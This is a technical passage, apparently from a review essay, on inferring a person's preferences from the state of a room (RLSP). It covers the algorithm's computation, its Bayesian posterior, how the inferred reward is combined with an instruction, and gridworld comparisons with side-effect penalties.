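Each sweep goes once through every combination of time, state, action and next state, so it takes about T × |S|² × |A| operations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The sweeps for F and G repeat this for each feature. The |S|² factor is a worst case, because an action in a grid world usually leads to only one or a few next states, and a program that skips the impossible ones needs only about T × |S| × |A| operations. The policy and the expected feature counts take up the most memory. The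 policy has T × |S| × |A| numbers, and the expected feature counts have one number per feature for every time and state. The forward sweeps need to keep only their latest values.

For example, a room of 25 squares with one vase has 50 states. If Alice can move in four directions or stand still, she has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of actions over 20 steps. A sweep that skips impossible transitions accounts for all of them in 20 × 50 × 5 = 5,000 operations. Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of operations but squares the number of sequences.

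Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's exact method cannot use this shortcut because it allows any summary of a path. It sums over all the plausible paths explicitly, so its running time grows exponentially with path length. To compare it with faster approximations on grids 9 and 11 squares wide, they had to discard every observation whose path was longer than 12 steps. RLSP can merge pasts because the summary it uses, the last state, does not depend on anything earlier in the path.

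One approximation simulates people with given reward weights and records how often the result matches the observation. It takes little compute but works badly for outcomes that are rare under the weights being tested. For example, an indifferent Alice leaves the vase intact after ten trips in only one of every 1,024 runs on average. A thousand simulations would therefore have a 38% chance of including no such run, which would make the estimated likelihood zero. Deep RLSP avoids this problem by simulating backwards from the observed state.

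Dynamic programming removes the exponential growth in computation with the horizon, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. With ten breakable vases, the same room has 25 × 2^10 = 25,600 states. With twenty, it has about 26 million, even if the furniture stays fixed. The algorithm also has to repeat all its sweeps at every step of gradient ascent, because changing θ changes the policy.

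### From the gradient to an estimate

Including a prior adds almost no computation. The log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, up to a constant, so the algorithm adds their gradients. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the extra term for each weight θ is −θ/σ², which pulls the weight towards zero in proportion to its size.

With a standard normal prior and an intact vase after two trips, the total gradient is

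−(e^θ + 4e^2θ) / (1 + e^θ + 2e^2θ) − θ

θ starts at zero and moves by half the gradient at each step, going to −0.63, −0.71, −0.72 and then −0.73, where it settles. At that point the expected broken-vase count for the modelled Alice is 0.73, although the observed past has none. The data therefore contribute −0.73 to the gradient, and the prior contributes +0.73, so the two cancel. If the vase is observed broken instead, the same procedure settles at +0.29.

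Without a prior, the algorithm would never converge in the intact case, because no finite θ maximises the likelihood. With the same step size, θ reaches −2.2 after ten steps and −4.1 after a hundred, so the answer would depend on when somebody stopped the program. A prior at least makes the assumption explicit, although the designer cannot learn from the room what σ should be.

Gradient ascent can also miss a better answer. For a fully observed trajectory in a deterministic world, the log-likelihood has no separate peaks, so following it uphill leads to the best value. Summing over unseen pasts removes this guarantee. Suppose Alice leaves the kitchen twice, each time for either the hall or the garden, and comes back. Every visit to the hall flips a lamp switch. The lamp was off at the start and is off when the robot arrives, so she visited the hall either twice or not at all. If θ is now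 the weight on being in the hall, the probability of this state is

p(off | θ) = (1 + e^2θ) / (1 + e^θ)²

This likelihood is 0.5 at θ = 0 and rises to 0.79 at both θ = 2 and θ = −2. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 3, the posterior has two equally high peaks, at about +1.9 and −1.9. The algorithm's starting point determines which peak it reaches. If it starts at exactly zero, the gradient is zero, so it stays there, at the low point between the peaks.

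### Sampling the whole posterior

The sampler that Shah and colleagues describe for approximating the whole posterior is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through possible values of θ. The walk starts at a random draw from the prior, and each candidate θ′ comes from a Gaussian centred on the current θ. The program accepts the candidate with probability

min(1, p(s_0 | θ′) p(θ′) / [p(s_0 | θ) p(θ)])

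The total probability of s_0 under the prior, which is hard to compute, cancels from the ratio.

In the two-trip example with an intact vase and a standard normal prior, a proposed move from 0 to −0.5 increases the product by 50%, so the program always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move two-thirds of the time, and a move from −0.5 to +0.5 only 29% of the time. The walk therefore spends most of its time at negative weights.

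The posterior has a mean of −0.77, close to the peak at −0.73, and a standard deviation of 0.81, compared with 1 before the robot looked. It leaves a 17% chance that Alice would rather have the vase broken, and a 5% chance that her weight is below −2.1. So one intact vase after two trips is weak evidence, which the peak alone would not show. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found something similar in a grid world with two kinds of terrain. Their data determined the ratio of the two rewards but left their scale uncertain, a difference that a single best estimate would have hidden.

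The method resembles that of *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ramachandran and Amir sampled rewards given recorded demonstrations. They also showed that a robot minimises its expected loss by acting on the mean of the posterior, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) recounts. With a linear reward, this follows because a plan's average value over many possible θ equals its value under the average θ. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues reduced the samples to their mean, so the robot made no other use of the uncertainty.

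The spread matters if the robot should be careful. Suppose a detour around the vase lowers the robot's reward by 1 unit, and breaking the vase adds the vase's weight to the reward once. A robot that acts on the mean weight of −0.77 goes straight through. A robot that guards against the worst 5% of cases plans as if the weight were −2.1 and takes the detour. In the lamp example, the mean is zero, as it would be if the robot were certain that Alice didn't care about the hall. But the samples would form two clusters, one on each side of zero, and the robot could learn which is right by asking Alice a single question. Shah and colleagues also suggest asking about features whose weights are certain but conflict with the specified reward.

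They dropped the sampler because it was slow and noisy, and both problems are easy to reproduce in the vase example. The average of 100 independent samples from that posterior has a standard error of 0.08, whereas gradient ascent came within 0.01 of its answer in four steps. Successive samples from a random walk are also correlated, so the sampler needs many more than 100 steps to reach even that accuracy. Every candidate, including those it rejects, needs a new backward sweep for the policy and a forward sweep for p(s_0).

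Later work on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations, has reduced the computational burden of sampling but not removed it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples mainly over action values and converts them into rewards, so it does not have to plan again for every proposed reward. ValueWalk extended sampling to continuous environments and did better at imitation than faster approximations, but it required a large amount of computation. RLSP would gain less from this method because every candidate reward would still need the forward sweep. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Markov chain Monte Carlo as scaling poorly to higher dimensions.

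The main alternative, variational inference, fits a distribution of a fixed shape to the posterior. It is faster, but its uncertainty estimates can be wrong, and measuring uncertainty is the reason to compute a posterior. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the posterior to decide what to ask a demonstrator, tried a variational method and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for that purpose. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead, a sampling method that follows the gradient of the log-posterior to make longer moves than a random walk. After 100 warm-up steps, it drew between 200 and 1,000 samples, depending on the environment, and kept every other one to reduce the correlation between them. The dynamic program in RLSP already computes the gradient that such a sampler needs, so in a small world the choice between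 a fast point estimate and a slow posterior is probably less stark than it seemed in 2019.

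## Combining the inferred reward with an instruction

A robot that simply maximised the inferred reward would usually do nothing. RLSP looks for weights that make s_0 a likely result of Alice's efforts, so, as Shah and colleagues point out, the inferred reward will very probably rate s_0 above other states. A robot that starts in s_0 and can stand still then has no reason to move. In his dissertation, Shah calls this a "status quo bias". The bias isn't absolute, because the reward is linear in the features. If two apples in a basket lead the robot to put a positive weight on apples, three apples will score higher. The robot can't gain in this way from a feature that is already at its maximum, such as a vase being intact.

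Shah has also written that he aims only to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about what people want without giving them extra work. He doesn't intend the inferred reward as a utility function for a robot to maximise. Without a good model of human mistakes, a robot cannot do better than the person it learns from, which mostly means leaving things as they are.

However, people give robots instructions because they want something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean it, even if she has just asked it to. The robot therefore has to combine the inferred reward with a conflicting reward based on the instruction.

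### Adding the two rewards

In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues added the two sets of weights:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

Here θ_Alice is the inferred reward, θ_spec is the specified reward, and λ sets how much the instruction counts.

Suppose the robot starts where Alice stopped, at the black door, and has ten steps. It can reach the purple door in three steps, breaking the vase on the second, or in five steps by going round. The instruction gives the purple door a weight of 1. The robot has inferred a weight of −0.73 on broken vases, as in the two-trip example, and 0.5 on the black door, because Alice went there. Counting the reward after every step gives these totals:

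| Plan | Total reward | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay at the black door | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| go round the vase | 6λ | 3 | 12 | 30 |
| go through the vase | 8λ − 6.57 | −2.57 | 9.43 | 33.43 |

The robot ignores the instruction if λ is below 0.83, and breaks the vase if λ is above about 3.3. Only values in between produce the behavior Alice wants. The limits also depend on the prior. With a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the inferred weight on broken vases was −1.87, which would raise the upper limit to 8.4.

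Shah and colleagues tuned λ separately for RLSP and each method they compared it with. This is reasonable in a gridworld whose true reward the experimenter has written down, but nobody has a true reward to tune against in a real room.

### Putting the instruction in the prior

In the other remedy they tested, the designer centres the Gaussian prior on θ_spec instead of zero, and the robot uses the weights that RLSP returns as its final reward. Each weight stays at its specified value unless the observed state carries information that moves it.

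Using a Gaussian centred on θ_spec as the prior resembles ordinary Bayesian reasoning, with the instruction as the robot's initial belief and the room as the evidence. This prior implies that, before the robot observes the room, Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she specified. Shah and colleagues argue that this is false. She has already arranged the room to suit herself, and she probably gives the instruction to change something about it, so the two rewards will differ in a predictable way. The prior still has to favour θ_spec, or the final reward won't motivate the robot to do what she asked.

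The conflict returns because choosing the prior's standard deviation requires the same compromise as choosing λ. Suppose Alice chose once between the two doors, the robot finds her at the black one, and only the weight on the purple door is unknown. If the door she chose counts for one step, a prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gives a final weight of 0.40. If it counts for three steps, the final weight is −0.16, and the robot avoids the door it was told to go to. A narrower prior, with a standard deviation of 0.1, keeps the weight at 0.97. But in the two-trip example, the same narrow prior would leave the weight on broken vases at about −0.01, so the robot would learn almost nothing from the intact vase.

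Shah and colleagues compared the two remedies in an appendix, using the vase room, the toy train and the batteries. They left out the apple world because its specified reward is zero everywhere, which makes the two methods identical. For the prior-based method, they varied the standard deviation of the Gaussian centred on θ_spec. For the additive method, they fixed λ at 1 and varied the standard deviation of the Gaussian centred on zero. A wider prior allows larger inferred weights, which has much the same effect as a smaller λ. They measured the true reward the robot earned as a fraction of what the best policy would earn.

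With ordinary planning the two methods often produced identical behaviour, since a deterministic plan either changes completely or not at all. To reveal smaller differences, the experimenters also added two levels of randomness to the robot's choice of actions. The methods still performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive one was slightly more robust. The additive method is also more practical because the two rewards don't need to use the same features. I would not read much more into the comparison, because in all three worlds the specified reward only left things out. A specified reward that favoured something Alice actively dislikes would pose a harder problem.

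### Treating the instruction as evidence

Both remedies take the specified weights at face value. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, instead treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer meant. It assumes that designers try out a reward in some training environment and keep it if the robot behaves well there. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the model as

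p(θ_spec | θ) ∝ exp(θ·F(θ_spec))

where F(θ_spec) stands for the feature counts that a robot can expect in the training environment if it optimises θ_spec. If that environment had no vases, the behaviour there would have been equally good whatever Alice thinks of vases. A specified weight of zero on broken vases then leaves the question open, and the room can settle it.

In a 2019 online discussion, a reader suggested to Shah that there must be a principled way to combine inverse reward design with RLSP. Shah agreed that they seemed to fit together, but pointed out that inverse reward design needs a training environment separate from the real world, whereas RLSP assumes a single complex environment in which the robot is already acting. If a designer did train the robot somewhere else first, inverse reward design could supply a distribution over rewards, which RLSP could use as its prior once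 the robot arrived in Alice's room. Shah thought the robot might then be able to simply maximise the resulting reward, without the risk-averse planning that inverse reward design on its own relies on to keep robots away from hazards the designer forgot. He added that testing this would be hard, because nobody had shaped the existing test worlds for inverse reward design to suit their preferences.

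Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of different kinds of evidence when these are independent given the reward. Alice's instruction and the state of her room are probably not independent in this way, since she decides what to ask for by looking at the room. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn more generally that if two sources conflict because at least one model of the person is wrong, every θ makes one of the observations very unlikely, and the product of the likelihoods can be meaningless. In such cases, they would rather have the robot become less certain.

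Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates a robot that optimises the first reward in some trajectories and the second in the rest, in random proportions. It then fits a single reward to the mixture by maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Repeating this produces a spread of plausible rewards. They proved that following any of these is no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two original rewards.

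That guarantee is weak in the vase room. Every reward in the spread also provably leads to feature counts that are a weighted average of those from the two original rewards, but no average of standing at the black door and running through the vase amounts to going around it. A variant called MIRD-IF does better here because it also simulates robots whose rewards take each weight from either original. With features for broken vases and the two doors, there are eight such combinations. One has the inferred weight on vases and the specified weights on both doors, which is what Alice wants, but the algorithm cannot identify it as the right one.

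Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran one test with a reward from RLSP. In a gridworld kitchen where the observed state contained a cake, RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes and close to zero on everything else. The specified reward also favoured cakes. With six of the seven methods they compared, the robot made another cake. The seventh, which treats both rewards as noisy Gaussian readings of the true one, failed because it assigned some probability to Alice disliking cake. Because the two rewards agreed, the test does not show how any of the methods would handle a conflict between RLSP and an instruction.

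### Separating Alice's task from her standing conditions

Part of the conflict comes from Alice's own errand. Her inferred reward includes both "go to the black door" and "do not break vases", but only the second should matter to a robot with a different job. Shah and colleagues propose splitting θ_Alice into θ_task, for whatever she was doing, and θ_frame, for the conditions she wants to hold meanwhile. ("Frame" comes from the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of having to specify what stays the same as well as what changes.) The robot would then optimise

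θ_frame + λ θ_spec

In the ten-step example, this removes the 0.5 on the black door, so any positive λ makes the robot move. The upper limit of 3.3 still applies.

One state is not enough to make the split. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest using data from many people who have different tasks but share the same θ_frame, or from one person whose tasks change over time. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) had already studied a similar problem, in which a person's reward is the sum of a fixed personal part and a known task reward. The robot cannot identify the fixed part from a single task, even if it fully observes the person's behaviour. But if it can choose the tasks freely, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the desired precision.

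Experiments with recorded demonstrations support the same conclusion. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms to do a task while moving at a set speed, which stood in for common sense. They gave the learner the task reward and had it infer the rest of the reward. With a reward learned from one kind of task, new robots reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on that task, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. They found that training on a wide variety of tasks was key to learning a reward that transfers.

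Another option, which Shah and Krasheninnikov mention, is to treat the standing conditions as constraints. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer constraints by looking for behaviour that a person avoided even though it would have earned more reward on a known task. With only one task, this method tends to forbid everything the person didn't happen to do. Several tasks narrow down what is forbidden, but their condition for identifying a constraint exactly calls for as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 250 for the room with 50 states and five actions.

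If Alice thinks in constraints, θ_frame may not exist. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that when people obey a shared limit, such as a maximum expected amount of damage, there may be no single penalty that explains their behaviour on two tasks. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the penalty differently for each task. To do the same, the robot would need a new λ for each instruction.

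### Asking Alice

Shah and colleagues also question whether the robot should combine the rewards at all. It could instead use the inferred reward to find conflicts, tell Alice about them and ask what she wants. Shah and Krasheninnikov call this the ideal and describe adding the rewards as a "simple heuristic" for demonstrating the algorithm. Shah's dissertation similarly treats the state of the room as the source of a prior belief, which the robot can correct through later interaction with the person.

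Work by Amin and colleagues gives some idea of how much help the robot might need. In one version of their problem, the robot proposes a plan for each new task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the plan's loss exceeds a tolerance ε. Even if the tasks arrive in the least helpful order, the number of plans that exceed this tolerance grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features. However, this bound assumes that the person demonstrates optimal behaviour, whereas RLSP assumes that the person's behaviour is noisy.

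In the vase room, a robot with a negative weight on broken vases could detect that its quickest route conflicts with that weight and ask about the conflict. If Alice rarely passed the vase, the inferred weight would be close to zero, so the robot would find no conflict and wouldn't ask.

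## Gridworld tests: vases, a toy train, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small gridworlds. For each one they wrote down a true reward, a specified reward that usually omits part of it, the state Alice started from, and the state in which the robot finds the room. RLSP inferred Alice's reward weights, and the robot planned with the sum of the inferred and specified rewards. They scored the robot by its expected true reward, as a fraction of the best policy's.

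The robot again has ten steps, and can reach the purple door in three by breaking the vase or in five by going round it. Lindner and colleagues, who later reused these gridworlds, give the true weights for the vase room as +1 on the purple door and −1 on broken vases. Going round earns 6, the maximum, and scores 1. The shorter route earns 8 for time at the door but loses 9 for the broken vase, so it scores −1/6. Standing still scores 0, so by this measure ignoring the instruction is better than breaking the vase to carry it out.

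In the main tests, the robot knew the start state as well as the observed state. Shah and colleagues chose this setting because it makes the results easier to analyse. It also gives RLSP a before-and-after comparison that a robot switched on in a real room would not have. In the apple world, for instance, the robot knew that the basket had started empty.

### The comparison policies

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three policies that ignore Alice's past. The simplest just follows the specified reward. Another adds a penalty for any deviation from the features of the observed state:

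r(s) = θ_spec·f(s) − λ‖f(s) − f(s_0)‖

(The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but the term only works as a penalty if it is negative.)

The remaining policy uses relative reachability, a measure of side effects from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. In the version that Shah and colleagues used, R(x; y) is the highest probability with which the robot could ever get from state x to state y. If the world is now in state s_t, and would have been in state s′_t had the robot done nothing, the penalty is

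d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is their number. In a room with one vase, the vase is intact in half of the states. Breaking it makes those states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. A simpler measure, which only checks whether the robot can still return to the baseline state, gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that grows with the damage. The relative reachability penalty does grow, though not in proportion. In a room with ten vases, it is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.999 for breaking all ten. With a fixed weight on the number of broken vases, as in RLSP, ten broken vases are ten times as bad as one.

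The outcomes were as follows:

| Policy | Vase room | Toy train | Apples | Batteries (easy) | Batteries (hard) | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Deviation penalty | succeeds | fails | fails | only with a small penalty | fails | succeeds |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | only with a small penalty | fails | succeeds |
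| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method that has one, so a success shows only that some λ produced the right behaviour. The failures are more informative because they occurred even with a well-chosen λ.

### The room with a vase

The first gridworld is the vase room, with features for broken vases, carpets and doors. Alice has walked to a door at the top of the room without stepping on the vase. The specified reward is only for reaching the purple door, so a robot that follows only this reward breaks the vase.

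RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, so the robot went around the vase. It also avoided the vase under both penalties. Breaking the vase would have changed an observed feature, which the deviation penalty discourages, and made every state with an intact vase unreachable, which the reachability penalty discourages. RLSP therefore works in the case that motivated it, but a general aversion to change works just as well there.

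RLSP also inferred a small positive weight on carpets, although the true reward has no such weight. Most paths from Alice's start state to the top door cross a carpet, so a modelled Alice who likes carpets is slightly more likely to end up at that door. Shah and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the few pasts that are consistent with both the start state and the observed state. (The effect largely disappears if the robot doesn't know where Alice started.)

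The preference for carpets did no harm in the test, because crossing a carpet doesn't damage it. If the robot had muddy wheels, the preference could do harm. The robot would have a mild reason to take the carpeted route, and that reason would come from the layout of the room rather than from anything Alice wants.

### The toy train

The next gridworld adds a toy train that runs along a fixed track and breaks if anyone steps on it. Shah and colleagues included it because Krakovna and colleagues had suggested testing whether a method can distinguish the robot's own effects from changes that happen anyway. The environment has one new feature for whether the train is broken and one for each position the train can occupy. The specified reward still depends only on the purple door, while the true reward also penalises broken vases and a broken train.

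RLSP inferred negative weights on broken vases and broken trains, and put no weight on any position of the train. The train moves regardless of what Alice wants, so weights on its positions do little to explain the observed state. The robot walked over a carpet to reach the purple door without disturbing the vase or the train.

With the deviation penalty, the robot immediately broke the train to keep it where it was, because on most steps the penalty is smaller for a broken train than for a running one. When the train moves on by one position, one position feature changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the Euclidean distance from the observed features is √2, or about 1.41. A train broken in its original position differs only in the "broken" feature, so the distance is 1. Tuning λ cannot solve this, because with a very small λ the robot in effect follows the specified reward, which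 also fails in this room.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the same fault in a gridworld modelled on a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. But if the penalty compares each state with the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, the robot takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. They fix this by comparing the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi then too, so the robot incurs no penalty for letting the customer eat.

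The same remedy explains why relative reachability succeeded with the toy train. The train would have moved even without the robot, so the method doesn't penalize its movement, but it does penalize breaking the train, which is irreversible. The robot took the same path as it did with RLSP. This test is therefore good evidence against comparing everything with a snapshot, but it doesn't show that a robot needs to reason about Alice.

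### Collecting apples

The apple world does require such reasoning, because its specified reward is zero everywhere. It has a basket and three trees that grow apples. The features are the number of apples in baskets, the number on trees, whether the robot is carrying an apple, and each location the robot could be in. The basket is empty in the start state and contains two apples in the observed state. The true reward is 1 for each apple in the basket.

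Without an instruction, every policy earns the same specified reward, so a robot that follows that reward may do anything. With the deviation penalty, the robot did nothing, because no state can earn more than zero under that penalty and standing still keeps the robot close to what it observed. Relative reachability didn't lead to any harvesting either. Both failures follow from the definitions, since a penalty can discourage actions but can't give a robot a reason to start a task. The comparison shows that RLSP can do something that penalties can't, though nobody designed the penalties to do it.

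RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in baskets, a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying apples. With these weights, the robot harvested apples as intended. Only the weight on apples in baskets matches the true reward. The other two arise because Alice had to pick each apple from a tree and carry it to the basket. Any past that ends with two apples in the basket therefore also has fewer apples on the trees and more steps spent carrying, so the gradient adjusts all three weights together.

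As long as there is room in the basket, the extra weights push the robot towards the same actions as the correct weight. But if the basket were full, a robot with the inferred reward would still gain by picking another apple and holding it, which the true reward would give it no reason to do.

The test also doesn't expose an ambiguity in why Alice picked two apples. She may have wanted as many as possible and had time for only two, or she may have needed two for a pie. RLSP could not have inferred that two were enough, because a reward that is linear in the number of apples can't express that. The true reward in the apple world is also linear, so a robot that keeps picking apples gets a perfect score.

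Shah and colleagues are unsure whether a robot should infer tasks like this one, because it might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice explicitly sets. The apple world cannot test this concern because Alice gives no instruction there. The test would be harder and more useful if she asked the robot to water the trees.

### Batteries for the train

In the fourth gridworld, a robot has to change something irreversibly to keep the room as Alice likes it. The room has the toy train again, now unbreakable, but no vases or carpets. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. The robot can pick up batteries and put them in the train, and nobody replaces the ones it uses. The features are the number of batteries, whether the train is running, the train's position, and whether the robot is at each door. The start state has two batteries and the observed state has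 one, because Alice has put the other in the train.

The true reward favours a running train and being at the purple door. The specified reward is the same in the easy version but includes only the door in the hard version.

A robot that follows only the specified reward succeeds in the easy version, since its instruction is complete. In the hard version it goes to the door and lets the train stop. The two penalties do no better in the hard version, because both count using up a battery as a side effect and so discourage the action missing from the instruction. In the easy version they succeed only if the penalty is small enough that the reward for a running train outweighs it.

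Krakovna and colleagues anticipated the easy version of the battery world with the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is irreversible, but a designer can set the penalty higher than the value of the few seconds saved by walking through a vase and lower than the reward for an omelette. This works only if the specified reward includes the omelette. In the hard version, the specified reward for a running train is zero, so under any positive penalty the robot has no reason to use a battery.

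Shah has made the same criticism of side-effect penalties in general. He would like such a penalty to prevent all catastrophes, let a robot do what people want, and be independent of human values. He worries that with relative reachability, any setting strong enough to prevent catastrophes would also prevent useful actions, and that intermediate settings might allow catastrophes and still block useful actions. RLSP is not independent of human values, which lets it allow changes that people want, and the hard battery version is a small example of this.

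RLSP succeeded in both versions. The robot picked up the remaining battery and then stayed at the purple door, except when delivering the battery to the train. However, the inferred reward penalized batteries as well as favoring a running train. Shah and colleagues say these two preferences are nearly indistinguishable.

A one-step example shows why. Suppose Alice decides once whether to give the train a battery, and the robot arrives after that decision has taken effect. If she gives it the battery, there is one battery left and the train is running. If not, there are two batteries and the train has stopped. With a weight b on each battery and a weight w on a running train, these outcomes are worth b + w and 2b. The probability that she gives the train the battery is therefore

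p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − w))

which depends only on the difference w − b. An Alice who likes a running train (w = 1) and is indifferent to batteries (b = 0) does this 73% of the time. So does an Alice who is indifferent to the train (w = 0) and wants to get rid of batteries (b = −1). The observed state can't distinguish between them, so the prior decides, and a Gaussian centred on zero divides the credit equally. With a standard deviation of 1, the best estimates are w = 0.34 and b = −0.34.

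In the actual gridworld, the two explanations differ slightly because Alice has to use the battery before the old charge runs out, but the difference is apparently too small to remove the inferred dislike of batteries. The test doesn't penalise this mistake, because only one battery is left and the train needs it, so the robot should take the same action under either weight. If Alice also kept spare batteries for a torch, a robot with the inferred reward would have a reason to dispose of them.

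The battery world also depends heavily on the known start state. One battery beside a running train is not in itself a sign that Alice has used one. The robot knows that she has because it knows that there used to be two. (It still delivers the battery in both versions if it considers every possible start state, but with somewhat different weights.)

### The far-away vase

RLSP fails in the last gridworld, which Shah and colleagues designed to show a limitation. Alice is known to have started in the bottom left corner. The vase is nowhere near the shortest path from there to her goal, but it is on the robot's path to the purple door. RLSP therefore inferred a weight close to zero for broken vases, and the robot walked through the vase, as did the robot that followed the specified reward. Both penalties again protected the vase, since neither depends on where Alice walked.

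Shah and colleagues marked this result as a failure in 2019. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues used the same room as an example of what cannot be learned, and said an algorithm *should not* learn anything significant about vases there. By that standard, the near-zero weight is correct. Shah is an author of both papers, so the difference is unlikely to be a dispute between rival groups.

The 2019 judgement concerns the outcome. The true reward penalises broken vases, and the robot broke one. The evidence was weak, but that does not make the outcome any better for the person who comes home to a broken vase.

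The 2021 judgement concerns the inference, since the vase is so far out of Alice's way that the likelihood is nearly flat. A method that inferred a strong preference from such a vase would have to treat everything Alice never did as something she deliberately avoided. In another room, the same mistake would make the robot avoid harmless actions just because Alice had never had a reason to take them.

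Both judgements seem right, because they apply to different steps. RLSP infers correctly from the evidence, but the robot then acts as if a lack of evidence meant that Alice doesn't care. A better estimate of the weight could not correct that error, because the room doesn't contain the information. The penalties succeed here without any evidence about Alice's wishes, and they protect the vase for the same reason that they leave the apples unpicked and the battery unused.

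A designer could combine the methods by using the inferred weights where the evidence is strong and a penalty for change where it is weak. Shah and colleagues did not test this, and the toy train shows that the choice of penalty would matter. The evidence about the train's positions is also weak, since Alice had no control over them. A deviation penalty on all features with weak evidence would save the far-away vase but give the robot a reason to break the train again. Relative reachability would avoid that problem, but in the battery world it would still discourage the robot from using the battery, so the designer would again have to find a suitable balance.

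In this room, the robot does better when it doesn't know where Alice started. Her possible routes then include some that pass the far-away vase, so the robot avoids the vase.

### How much the tests show

RLSP distinguished damage that Alice had avoided (the vase), a result she had worked for (the apples) and a change she could not control (the train's movement). Neither penalty handled all three. These results are evidence that a final state, together with the dynamics, can reveal which features of a room are there because somebody wanted them, which is the central claim about the likelihood. However, nearly everything else the method needed was already in place in these rooms.

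A person had already chosen the number of broken vases as a feature, so in the vase room RLSP only had to find the sign and size of a few weights. It also had the exact dynamics, which showed that a broken vase stays broken and that the train moves by itself. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, but argue that a robot with only one observed state needs them. If it doesn't know how the world works, it can hardly tell whether a person produced some aspect of the room.

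The methods also had different information. RLSP had the features, the dynamics, the start state and the length of Alice's past. The deviation penalty used only the features and the observed state, and relative reachability needed the dynamics but no list of features. Shah and colleagues say that a feature-based version of relative reachability would behave similarly, which is plausible, since it would still penalize using up batteries. Still, part of RLSP's advantage comes from having more information about the room.

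Alice is hypothetical, and Shah and colleagues chose each room's start state, observed state and true reward. The tests therefore can't show whether the rooms of real people, who tidy up irregularly and leave things in odd places, would support the same inferences. In their plain-language account, Shah and Krasheninnikov say that they designed the gridworlds to "showcase" the properties of RLSP, though to their credit they included one in which it fails. We can't estimate from five hand-made layouts how often RLSP would succeed in rooms that somebody else had designed.

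The treatment of λ raises the same difficulty. When Lindner and colleagues reused the gridworlds, they applied λ to the inferred reward instead of the specified one, started it at zero, and raised it until the robot's behaviour changed. This procedure relies on knowing that the specified reward produces bad behaviour on its own. They knew this because the specified reward in these tests is meant to do so, but a designer who knew it about a real robot would presumably correct the reward.

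Gridworlds for testing side effects already existed in 2019, but Shah says he and his colleagues did not use them because no person has been acting on their preferences in those worlds before the robot arrives. This makes RLSP's main assumption false, so the method would very likely fail. He thinks benchmarks often leave out part of the real problem in this way because their designers didn't realise that it mattered.

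The worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used support this explanation. In one of them, a box blocks the robot's way. The robot can push it to the right, or take a shorter path by pushing it down into a corner, where nobody can get it out. If RLSP were run on the assumption that Alice had already spent twenty steps in that room, it might infer from the unmoved box that she didn't want anyone to move it at all. The sushi belt world is a worse fit for RLSP. The belt moves one square per step, so a dish that is still on it can't have been there for long. Unless Alice could have put the dish there herself, a long enough past is impossible, so the likelihood is zero for every θ and there is no gradient to follow.

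Later tests still leave out the person. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports experiments in a grid where patterns of living cells change by themselves. The measure of side effects is the distance between the final arrangement of the green cells and the one they would have reached if left alone. This is a reasonable way to measure disturbance, but nobody arranged the green cells to suit themselves, so RLSP would have nothing to learn from them.

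Shah expects that RLSP could solve most of the existing side-effect tests if it had good learned features, a large and accurate model of the world and unlimited computation, and if the tests were first placed in a more realistic setting. None of these experiments tests that prediction. In a more modest experiment, people would do chores in a simulated house, and the experimenters would keep only the final state of each session and ask them afterwards what they would mind a robot changing. The experimenters could then score RLSP against preferences they had not written themselves.

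## What the inference assumes about the world, the features and the person

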